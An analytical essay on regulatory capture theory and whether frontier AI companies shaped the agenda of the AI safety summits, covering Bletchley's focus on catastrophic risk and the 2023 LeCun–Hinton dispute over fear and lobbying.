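# Regulatory capture and the AI summits: the charge against industry and the evidence

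## What regulatory capture means, and what the AI summits can decide

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Scholars developed the idea by studying American railways, airlines and trucking, and since 2023 critics have applied it to artificial intelligence. They focus on a small group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

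Much of the criticism concerns the international AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Ministers attended alongside executives of companies they might later regulate. Critics allege that the companies used this access, and their public warnings about catastrophic risk, to shape rules in their own favour. Catastrophic risk here means mass casualties or loss of human control over AI, as distinct from harms such as discrimination or job loss.

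The allegation comes in two versions. In one, the companies wanted strict rules that would keep rivals out of the market. In the other, they wanted weak rules, or none beyond their own promises. Both have a long history outside AI.

### From acquired regulation to weakened regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mostly for its benefit. He rejected the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He reasoned that industries have good reason to seek the use of the state's power to tax, forbid and compel, because no private firm has that power. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, and the existing ones then have to share it. Limits on entry avoid this problem, so Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over new competitors.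 One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

In the article, Stigler described entry-barrier capture, in which incumbents, the firms already established in a market, obtain strict rules that new rivals cannot afford to meet. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, though later writers attached it firmly to his name.

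Firms can also gain from weak rules. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms persuade governments to weaken rules, delay them or accept voluntary promises instead. Their examples include two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that such pressure is "probably now considerably more common" than pressure for more regulation. One reason is that firms can unite more easily behind lower costs than behind an entry barrier, which helps some of them and hurts others. The judgement is based on American agencies and predates the AI debate, so it gives a starting point for what to expect from AI companies but is not evidence of what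 they did.

Capture also comes in degrees, which Moss and Carpenter express with an inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the value that capture destroys. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is positive, since the rule is still worth having, and strong if it is negative. For example, a rule with benefits of 10 and costs of 4 would give the public a net gain of 6 without capture. If capture destroys 3 units of value, the public still gains 3, so the capture is weak. If it destroys 7, the capture is strong, because the public loses 1 and would do better to scrap the rule or start again.

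Whether a rule is captured depends on how it compares with the rule that would have existed without industry influence, so "better than nothing" is an incomplete defence of a soft AI policy. But a weakly captured rule is still better than no rule, so showing that a policy is captured is not enough to justify abolishing it.

### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily, and they say an accuser should have to show three things. The first is a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one definite enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong. The second is that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is that the industry acted with intent, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of that shift. They concede that requiring intent may lead scholars to miss real cases,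 but they accept the risk because they regard false diagnoses as a much more common error.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost entirely in name, and that as it aged it would adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that a lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture, not that the commission went on to behave that way. Similarly, a leaked memo from an AI company could establish motive and perhaps intent, but someone would still have to examine the policy.

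In the other episode, in 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. Existing stations gained from the scarcity, and the decision became a textbook case of capture. Moss and a co-author, Jonathan Decker, reexamined the record and found no sign that broadcasters had applied improper pressure. Broadcasters probably had little need to, since listeners and radio manufacturers wanted the same decision.

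The most developed definition for AI comes from Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. They say capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. By this definition, it isn't capture if companies persuade a legislature to pass a law that benefits the public, or if a government writes a harmful law without any help from companies, though the second is a policy failure. Wei and colleagues add that some industry participation is desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that the companies hold.

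The hard part of any such definition is deciding what the public interest is. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, illustrates the difficulty with a lawsuit over credit-card fees. In 1992 a Californian customer, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging late fees that she said broke state law. During the case, the federal bank regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which made them subject only to the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. This looks like capture, but Kwak grants that one can defend the rule, because a bank that need not follow fifty sets of fee limits may offer cheaper credit. He also warns against reasoning backwards from disaster, since a sensible policy can turn out badly by chance. It is fairer to judge a policy by what people could have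 known at the time.

Daniel Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, an online magazine on competition and regulation, suggests using enacted statutes as one measure of the public interest, so that capture means a departure from what the legislature intended. This measure works poorly for the AI summits because most of the governments present had no AI statute when the summits began. There is also no agreed list of aims to use instead. Wei and colleagues conducted 17 expert interviews and found 14 different goals for AI regulation.

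Put together, these standards give three questions to ask of any case:

- Influence: did the companies act to shape the outcome, and through what channel?
- Outcome: did the outcome serve the companies at the public's expense?
- Counterfactual: would the outcome have been different without them?

The radio case does not establish influence, and probably not the counterfactual either, because the commission had broad support for what it did. The credit-card case does not establish the outcome. Critics of the AI companies often have good evidence of influence, since they can draw on records of meetings, guest lists and lobbying disclosures. Their case is usually weakest on the counterfactual, because governments have their own reasons for wanting light or strict rules.

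### Why the two versions pull against each other

Commentators on AI who speak of capture mostly mean the entry-barrier kind, as Wei and colleagues note. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is a recent legal version of the argument. It argues that a badly designed technology rule benefits a few large firms and spreads its costs thinly over everyone else. The firms therefore organise while the public does not, and companies like Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules that should constrain them. Dickinson recommends that courts apply the existing general law of fraud, injury and contract to AI, and that legislatures seldom write new statutes for it. Someone who holds the corrosive version would say that this would give the companies what they were lobbying for.

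The two camps also read the same conduct in opposite ways. Suppose a developer publicly calls for a licence that every builder of large models must obtain. The entry-barrier version predicts this, but the corrosive version doesn't easily explain it, because a firm that wants light rules has little reason to ask for a licensing agency. If the developer instead lobbies to strike the licensing clause from a bill, it is doing what the corrosive version predicts. That is hard to reconcile with the entry-barrier version, since an incumbent hoping the clause will protect it from competitors should be defending the clause.

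Someone can hold both versions, but only by giving more detail. Different companies may want different things, or one company may change its mind as its market position changes. A firm might praise regulation in general while fighting each bill, or ask for strict rules on future models to delay rules on present ones. It might also want a law that burdens a rival's way of doing business much more than its own. For example, a law might impose a duty that is easy to meet for a company selling access to a model on its own servers but impossible for one releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

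Each of these is a narrower claim than "the companies captured the rules" and needs its own evidence. Unless the charge is specific, a company's support for a rule and its opposition to it both count as proof, and no evidence could disprove the charge. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, saw a related problem in the older literature. He noted that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is practically certain to find some.

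### A fixed cost, with and without an exemption

Entry-barrier capture works mainly because a fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. In a hypothetical case, a rule costs every company $2 million a year in staff, testing and paperwork. That is 0.01% of revenue for an incumbent with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $10 million, which could easily wipe out the start-up's profit. If the rule drives the start-up out of the market, the incumbent may come out ahead despite the cost.

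All of this can happen even when the rule is a good one. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, drug approval and banking. Proving that a medicine is safe and effective is expensive, and large firms can afford it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A legislature may decide that safety is worth the lost competition.

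It can also remove most of the effect with an exemption. If the rule applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and the incumbent still pays 0.01% of its revenue. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold, where the fixed cost of $2 million is 0.4% of revenue. Anyone who claims that a bill protects incumbents through compliance costs can therefore start with the likely fixed cost and the company size at which the duties begin. The measure of size matters too, because a threshold based on computing power would cover a start-up that had little revenue but trained a very large model with investors' money.

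Exemptions for small firms can also result from political influence. Stigler found that when the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received a quota equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. He reasoned that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Wei and colleagues count special exceptions for particular companies among the outcomes that can amount to capture. An exemption for small developers weakens the entry-barrier charge against large ones, but we would still need to know who asked for it and whether the public gains.

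### Bootleggers and Baptists

Many people who call for strict AI rules have no financial stake in them and plainly believe what they say. Capture theory can account for them. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) described an alliance behind American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists backed the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers backed them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed while working in government that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in abolishing a costly rule.

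Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle put more stress on the division of labour. Baptists justify the rule publicly and help to police it once it exists, while bootleggers stay out of sight and supply money and political effort. He argued that lasting social regulation tends to need both.

He also explained how to tell the two apart by looking at the details of a rule. A bootlegger wants a ban on legal Sunday sales but not on Sunday drinking, because he would lose his customers, though a Baptist might welcome a drinking ban. Yandle's favourite modern case was the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, including those that burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law. So did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the requirement took away the advantage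 of their low-sulphur competitors in the west.

In the AI debate, researchers who fear catastrophe are usually described as the Baptists and frontier developers as the bootleggers. But a campaign against AI rules may also have both, with people who sincerely value open research alongside companies that want to avoid the expense of testing. A single company may employ both types, which makes it hard to settle arguments about what the company really believes.

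Yandle's theory explains how a self-interested party can profit from a sincere one, but it cannot establish that the rule they both want is bad. If the scientific case for testing dangerous models is sound, it stays sound when an incumbent also stands to gain, and the three questions still need answers. The theory does suggest examining the particular clauses that a company supports and asking whether someone worried only about safety would have written them the same way.

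### Influence that needs no bargain

Campaign money and the prospect of a later job in industry are the familiar channels of influence. Two others matter more at a summit, where officials and executives mostly talk. One is cultural capture, in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does. Engstrom (2013) calls it a "creeping colonization of ideas", and Kwak traces it to people's ordinary tendency to adopt views more readily from those they consider part of their own group, look up to, or meet often.

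The other is information capture. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term for a flood of material that leaves an agency unable to tell what matters. Wei and colleagues use it more broadly, to include companies that withhold facts or release them selectively. Their sense fits AI better because a developer knows far more about its model than any government does.

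Both channels are harder to document than a donation, but Carpenter and Moss make no allowance for this. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms set out to bring it about for private gain.

### What a summit can decide

By October 2026 governments had held four AI summits. Geneva is to host the next one in 2027.

| Date | Host | Main output | Legal force |
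|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration by governments | None |
| May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul) | Seoul Declaration by governments; Frontier AI Safety Commitments by companies | None; the company commitments are voluntary |
| February 2025 | France, with India (Paris) | Joint statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | None |
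| February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | Summit declaration by governments | None |

A serious objection to the whole charge is that a summit cannot pass statutes, issue licences or fine anyone, and has no inspectors. Stigler's theory depends on the state's power to coerce. A summit declaration gives no one that power, so an incumbent cannot use it to shut out a rival. On this view, there is no regulator at a summit to capture, and the companies' presence is a matter of publicity.

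The usual reply is that industry can influence a law before anyone starts drafting it. Agenda-setting means influence over which problems people discuss and how they frame them. Wei and colleagues include it among the mechanisms of capture because regulators may later adopt the priorities and models of risk that industry has put forward. In this way, a summit declaration with no legal force can still shape what a later law covers. Suppose a summit spends two days on loss of control over future models and twenty minutes on AI in hiring. Officials go home and set up a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Three years later the legislature writes duties around those tests, because they already exist and the staff understand them, and leaves discrimination in hiring for another bill.

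A second reply, which belongs to the corrosive version, is that a voluntary promise can take the place of a statute. A minister who can point to commitments that companies have signed has a reason to postpone legislation. The companies are then left with self-regulation, under rules that they write, apply and check themselves, without legal penalties. Olney saw the same advantage for the railroads in a commission that supervised them only in name.

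Both replies answer the claim that summits are too weak to matter, but they also give the critic more to prove. To show capture of an ordinary regulator, a critic has to connect a company to a rule. For a summit, the critic has to connect the company to the agenda and the agenda to a later rule, or else identify a bill that a government would have passed if the promises had not been available. Governments also have their own agendas, so the host may have put a topic that suits the companies on the programme for its own reasons.

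## How the Bletchley summit came to focus on catastrophic risk

Before the summit opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, the British government had narrowed its agenda to two risks: misuse, such as an attacker getting a model's help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government explained the choice in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its public introduction to the event. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to international bodies already working on them and to each country's own policy.

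Critics say the summit's focus on catastrophic risk came from the AI companies. The companies had early access to the prime minister in 2023, but the government also had its own reasons for choosing that focus.

### From the US Senate to Downing Street

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain capability threshold. He went further when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license powerful models and could revoke licences. He also called for safety tests before release, including tests of whether a model can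 copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts.

Licensing is the classic way for established firms to use regulation to keep competitors out. At the hearing, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, warned explicitly of regulatory capture. He described rules that achieve little except to burden small firms until "only the big players can do it". But he too wanted an agency and pre-release review, modelled on American drug approval.

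Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and a few others, not on start-ups and open-source projects. He suggested drawing the line by computing power or, preferably, by what a model can do. When Senator Cory Booker asked about concentration in the industry, Altman said that having few developers of the most advanced models had some benefits, because there would be fewer to watch, but that customers still needed a choice.

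Another of Altman's answers fits the corrosive version better. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much technology, Altman replied that he meant licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, and not for what models could do at the time. He supported lighter duties for existing products, including labels on generated images and independent audits. The strictest part of his proposal therefore applied to products that OpenAI did not yet sell.

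The industry was also divided. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and at first said she saw no need for a new agency. Congress did not create one. By May 2025 Altman was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) contrasted that hearing with his first.

Eight days after the 2023 hearing, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", as well as voluntary actions the companies were considering. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with £100 million of initial funding.

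Sunak announced the summit two weeks later, on 7 June. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* prominently cited a warning from "dozens of leading experts" the week before and mentioned the Downing Street meeting further down. It also quoted Hassabis and Amodei in support. The subject was still fairly broad, since the summit was to consider the risks of AI "including frontier systems".

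The summit's focus narrowed over the summer. In August, officials named the venue and promised talks on safety "at the frontier of AI technology" in the UK Government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*. On 4 September the UK Government (2023) added that delegates would discuss how frontier developers could put risk-reduction measures into practice. By October Sunak wanted other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

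The UK Government published five objectives for the summit, among them a shared understanding of frontier risks, cooperation on research, and "appropriate measures" for individual organisations to take. None of them included the licence Altman had proposed or any other binding rule, and officials welcomed voluntary measures as an interim step. If the companies shaped this agenda, they got attention to future dangers without a legal barrier against rivals, which is closer to the corrosive version of capture than to the entry-barrier version.

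But the executives who came to Downing Street in May 2023 were probably not responsible for the absence of binding rules. The government had already decided against an early AI statute in a White Paper that March.

### How "frontier AI" entered government language

Much of the suspicion about the agenda concerns the word "frontier". *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023 by a group that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, academics and people from think tanks, used "frontier AI" for highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It discussed registration and licensing for such models. Later that month Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards.

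The four companies defined the term differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, they reserved it for large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this definition excludes every product on the market, because even a company's best model becomes one of the most advanced existing models once it is released.

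Andrew Strait was then an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society. He called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation. Others explicitly accused the companies of wanting to delay rules so that their current products would escape them.

The British government adopted the word but changed the definition. In its introduction to the summit, it included models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and acknowledged that it had built on definitions from civil society and companies. The phrase "match or" extends the definition to the best current models. The government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, published a week before the summit, confirmed that the term covered the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, as Google's chatbot was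 then called.

So Strait's objection holds against the companies' definition but not, on this point, against the government's. The term still confused even specialists. The Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, told readers before the summit that ChatGPT did not count as frontier AI, even the paid version that ran on GPT-4.

Officials wrote of "frontier AI labs" on 7 June, a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared and before the Forum existed, so they probably picked up the term from the developers and safety researchers who already used it among themselves. In September the government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Adopting the industry's vocabulary is how cultural capture would look from outside, but officials can use an industry's word and still regulate the industry. The definition matters more, and the government departed from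 the companies' text in the direction its critics wanted.

### The advisers and their interests

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce on 18 June. He had founded the concert-listing company Songkick, helped found the investment fund Plural, and co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. Ministers knew his views before they hired him, because in April 2023 he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling on governments to slow what he called the race to "God-like AI".

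His investments were the more obvious difficulty. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said he had agreed to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT) or safety tools for them. Officials promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work changed. The announcement did not list the holdings, so readers could not judge how large the conflict had been. It also said that AI companies had promised to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models.

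Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, prepared it with Jonathan Black, a senior official. The Citizens (2023), a British campaign group, pointed out that Clifford was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups. The company had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. Both men had also invested in 2017.

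Hassabis, the chief executive of a frontier developer, had a stake in Entrepreneur First, the company of Clifford, who was arranging the summit. The Citizens did not show that Clifford had a stake in Google DeepMind. Entrepreneur First also makes its money from new firms, which would suffer from a high barrier to entry. The relationship gives a reason to suspect familiarity and easy access, but less reason to think that Clifford would profit from rules that protected Google.

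*How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, a September 2023 Politico article by Laurie Clarke, made the broader argument that people linked to effective altruism were influencing British policy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard the risk of an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

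Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the experts' warning that the government cited in June. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board and was one of eight experts who commented on the government's discussion paper.

The board's full membership looks less like a faction. The Taskforce's first progress report, also from September, listed the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Christiano and Clifford alongside the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security, and a doctor who had led the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The paper's reviewers included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist well known for his scepticism about forecasts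 of AI catastrophe.

Hogarth could cite his divestments, and Clifford had stepped back from his company during his appointment. Supporters of effective altruism reject the idea that it is a hidden sect. When the same charge became prominent in American politics in 2025, Roytburg (2025) quoted one defender who joked that he would like to see a cult devoted to "saving 50,000 lives a year". These replies don't settle whether like-minded advisers crowded out other opinions, which can happen without financial interests or concealment.

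A foundation that pays for research on catastrophe is not a regulated firm, so its influence is regulatory capture only if it acts for the industry or shares the industry's financial interests. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit, and Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic. These ties make it harder to tell Yandle's Baptists from his bootleggers. But the people Clarke described were mostly asking for restrictions on the companies, and Hogarth had asked for the industry to slow down.

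### Reasons that did not need the companies

In the spring of 2023, many scientists who did not work for AI companies were warning about catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, left Google that May so he could speak freely, and Bengio worked at a university. Both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May, a single sentence comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other eminent scientists thought the fear was misplaced, and some accused the companies of spreading it. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as in "a state of panic" when Sunak announced the summit a week after the statement.

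The statement is imperfect evidence against company influence, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei also signed it, six days after meeting Sunak. The government's phrase "leading experts" covered both the independent scientists and the heads of the three companies. Still, a government that had never met the executives could have taken the same warning from Hinton and Bengio seriously.

The UK Government also had other advice. Before the summit, officials released several papers on the risks, which the government listed with Sunak's speech that October. One was an assessment of security risks from generative AI up to 2025 that drew on intelligence sources. Another, from the Government Office for Science, set out scenarios to 2030. Intelligence agencies have professional reasons to worry about weapons and cyber attacks, regardless of what the companies tell them.

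Sunak also had a diplomatic motive. In the June announcement, the UK Government wrote that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI, and that the country was third in the world behind the United States and China. Sunak was in Washington that week to see President Biden, and the security company NCC Group's *News reaction* (2023) reports that he was asked there whether Britain was too small to be the centre of AI regulation. UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit* records that Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden presented the summit to the UN General Assembly in September. That month, ministers told Parliament that Britain was a "world-leader" in safe AI innovation, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023).

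As a newcomer to AI diplomacy, the summit needed a subject that other bodies had not already taken up. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with uses such as hiring and credit. The Council of Europe was drafting a treaty, and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had published principles on AI in 2019. The most dangerous capabilities of the newest models were still largely unaddressed. This fits the UK Government's stated reason for the summit's narrow scope, which was that it should be "complementary and not duplicative" of existing work.

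Diplomacy helps explain why Britain wanted a subject that no one else had claimed, but it explains less well why ministers found catastrophic risk convincing. The diplomacy was also tied to commerce. The June announcement promoted investment as well, with officials welcoming new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic and a new European AI headquarters for the American software company Palantir. Google DeepMind was already based in London. A government that wants companies to invest has a reason to treat them well even if they never ask for anything. Influence of this kind would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test of intent.

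The companies' influence on the summit is therefore uncertain. Without them, the government would very probably still have had the warnings, the security concerns and the wish to host an event, but it might not have narrowed the agenda as much.

### Did talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

The more common complaint is that the agenda left out present harms such as discrimination, misinformation and insecure work. According to this distraction argument, attention is scarce, so time spent on hypothetical disasters leaves less for these problems. Companies would benefit even if they fully believed their own warnings, because regulation of present harms would affect products they already sell.

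Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one form of the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the hypotheses to the results. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

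Reading the alarming headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms did not fall and stayed high. This is evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms. Across the experiments, participants worried much more about immediate risks than about existential ones.

The sample was large, so this is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and one fear displaces another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of repeated coverage, since the participants read a few headlines and answered a questionnaire.

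It also measures individuals' worries, not how a summit sets its agenda. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a summit's organisers must decide which subjects get a session, and Bletchley had two days and around 100 seats. Ministers then assign staff and money, which are also limited.

The summit only partly excluded other risks. In the chair's statement, the UK Government singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also recorded "substantive discussion" of wider effects on society. The government's discussion paper had already covered bias, jobs and the degradation of public information. It also covered two subjects that the companies had no obvious reason to promote: the concentration of market power among frontier developers, and developers' lack of sufficient incentive to invest in safety,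 because much of the harm falls on other people.

The chairs of the roundtables noted in their published summaries (UK Government, 2023) that nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, and called for particular concern about misuse. They also mentioned benefits for transparency and research and asked for an open debate. The warning is technically correct, but it is also inconvenient for Meta and convenient for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which kept their best models on their own servers.

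To show that attention to catastrophic risk crowded out present harms in policy, critics would need to find work on those harms that slowed down as a result. British spending gives them some support. In February 2024 the government gave existing regulators, who were responsible for most everyday harms from AI, £10 million to build up their expertise, a tenth of the Taskforce's initial £100 million. The comparison is rough, since regulators have other budgets and testing large models is expensive. The government had also committed the Taskforce's money in April 2023, before the executives' visit.

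Other evidence counts against the charge of regulatory capture. European negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and kept its duties for AI in hiring, education and credit. President Biden's executive order, signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, combined reporting duties for the most powerful models with instructions on discrimination and workers' rights. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American foreign-policy think tank CSIS, noted the controversy over long-term risks but still judged the summit a substantive contribution to AI governance.

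A House of Lords committee took up much of the critics' case. In February 2024 it concluded that government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary from a society for technology lawyers. The committee also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, and its report (House of Lords, 2024) has separate sections on capture and conflicts of interest. After the government replied, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, complained that ministers were doing too little to protect public bodies against capture, Computer Weekly reported.

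The committee wanted more work on near-term security and social risks, but it also told the government to "rebalance towards boosting opportunities". It feared that Britain would otherwise fall behind its competitors and come to depend on foreign technology companies.

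## The 2023 dispute among AI scientists over fear and lobbying

Leading AI scientists had been arguing publicly about regulatory capture for four months when the Lords committee warned of it in February 2024. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, thought companies were exaggerating the danger of AI to hold back competitors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio thought the danger was real. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so governments could not settle the question by deferring to the most eminent scientist.

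### The exchange before the summit

In an interview with the Financial Times in October 2023, LeCun said that those who wanted controls on AI research "want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He blamed a "superiority complex" among leading companies, which he said trusted only themselves to build AI safely, and he called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous".

On 29 October, three days before the summit opened, Yann LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post on X quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he addressed the post to Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose "fear-mongering" he thought was giving corporate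 lobbyists ammunition.

Ng went further in an interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, saying that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 31 October 2023). Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quotes him calling that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". In his newsletter that week, according to VentureBeat, Ng wrote that he worried most that "overhyped risks" would lead to rules that suppressed open-source AI.

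Hassabis replied to LeCun on 31 October, telling CNBC that Google DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture and that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by people with bad intentions, and loss of control over systems more capable than humans. The summit's agenda concentrated on the last two. Hassabis wanted to start discussing regulation early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

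Hinton replied on X that Ng was describing the risk of extinction as "a big-tech conspiracy", and that one fact that did not fit this was Hinton's own departure from Google. LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

A few days before the summit, Bengio wrote in Canada's *Globe and Mail* that the major risks were "keeping me up at night". He and Hinton had just joined 22 other experts in proposing that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

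On 31 October LeCun and Ng also signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which eventually gathered 1,821 signatures. Several signatories had a commercial interest in open models, including Joelle Pineau of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral. Others had no model to sell, such as Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against bias in AI, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Two researchers from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, also signed.

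The signatories argued more carefully than LeCun and Ng had. They granted that people can abuse open models, but said that people can abuse closed ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They warned that rushing towards "the wrong kind of regulation can lead to concentrations of power". They did not claim that anyone was lying or that extinction was impossible.

At the summit, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause in AI development, said "this debate is starting to melt away". Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* shows that he meant the argument between people worried about catastrophe and people worried about present harms. He thought the two groups needed each other as allies to obtain safety standards. The argument over open models continued.

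### Four premises

LeCun and Ng did not set out their case formally, but it rests on four premises:

1. The risk that AI will wipe out humanity is greatly exaggerated.
2. The companies that warn of this risk would gain from the rules that their warnings produce.
3. Those rules would fall hardest on open-weight models.
4. Without open-weight models, a small number of companies would control AI.

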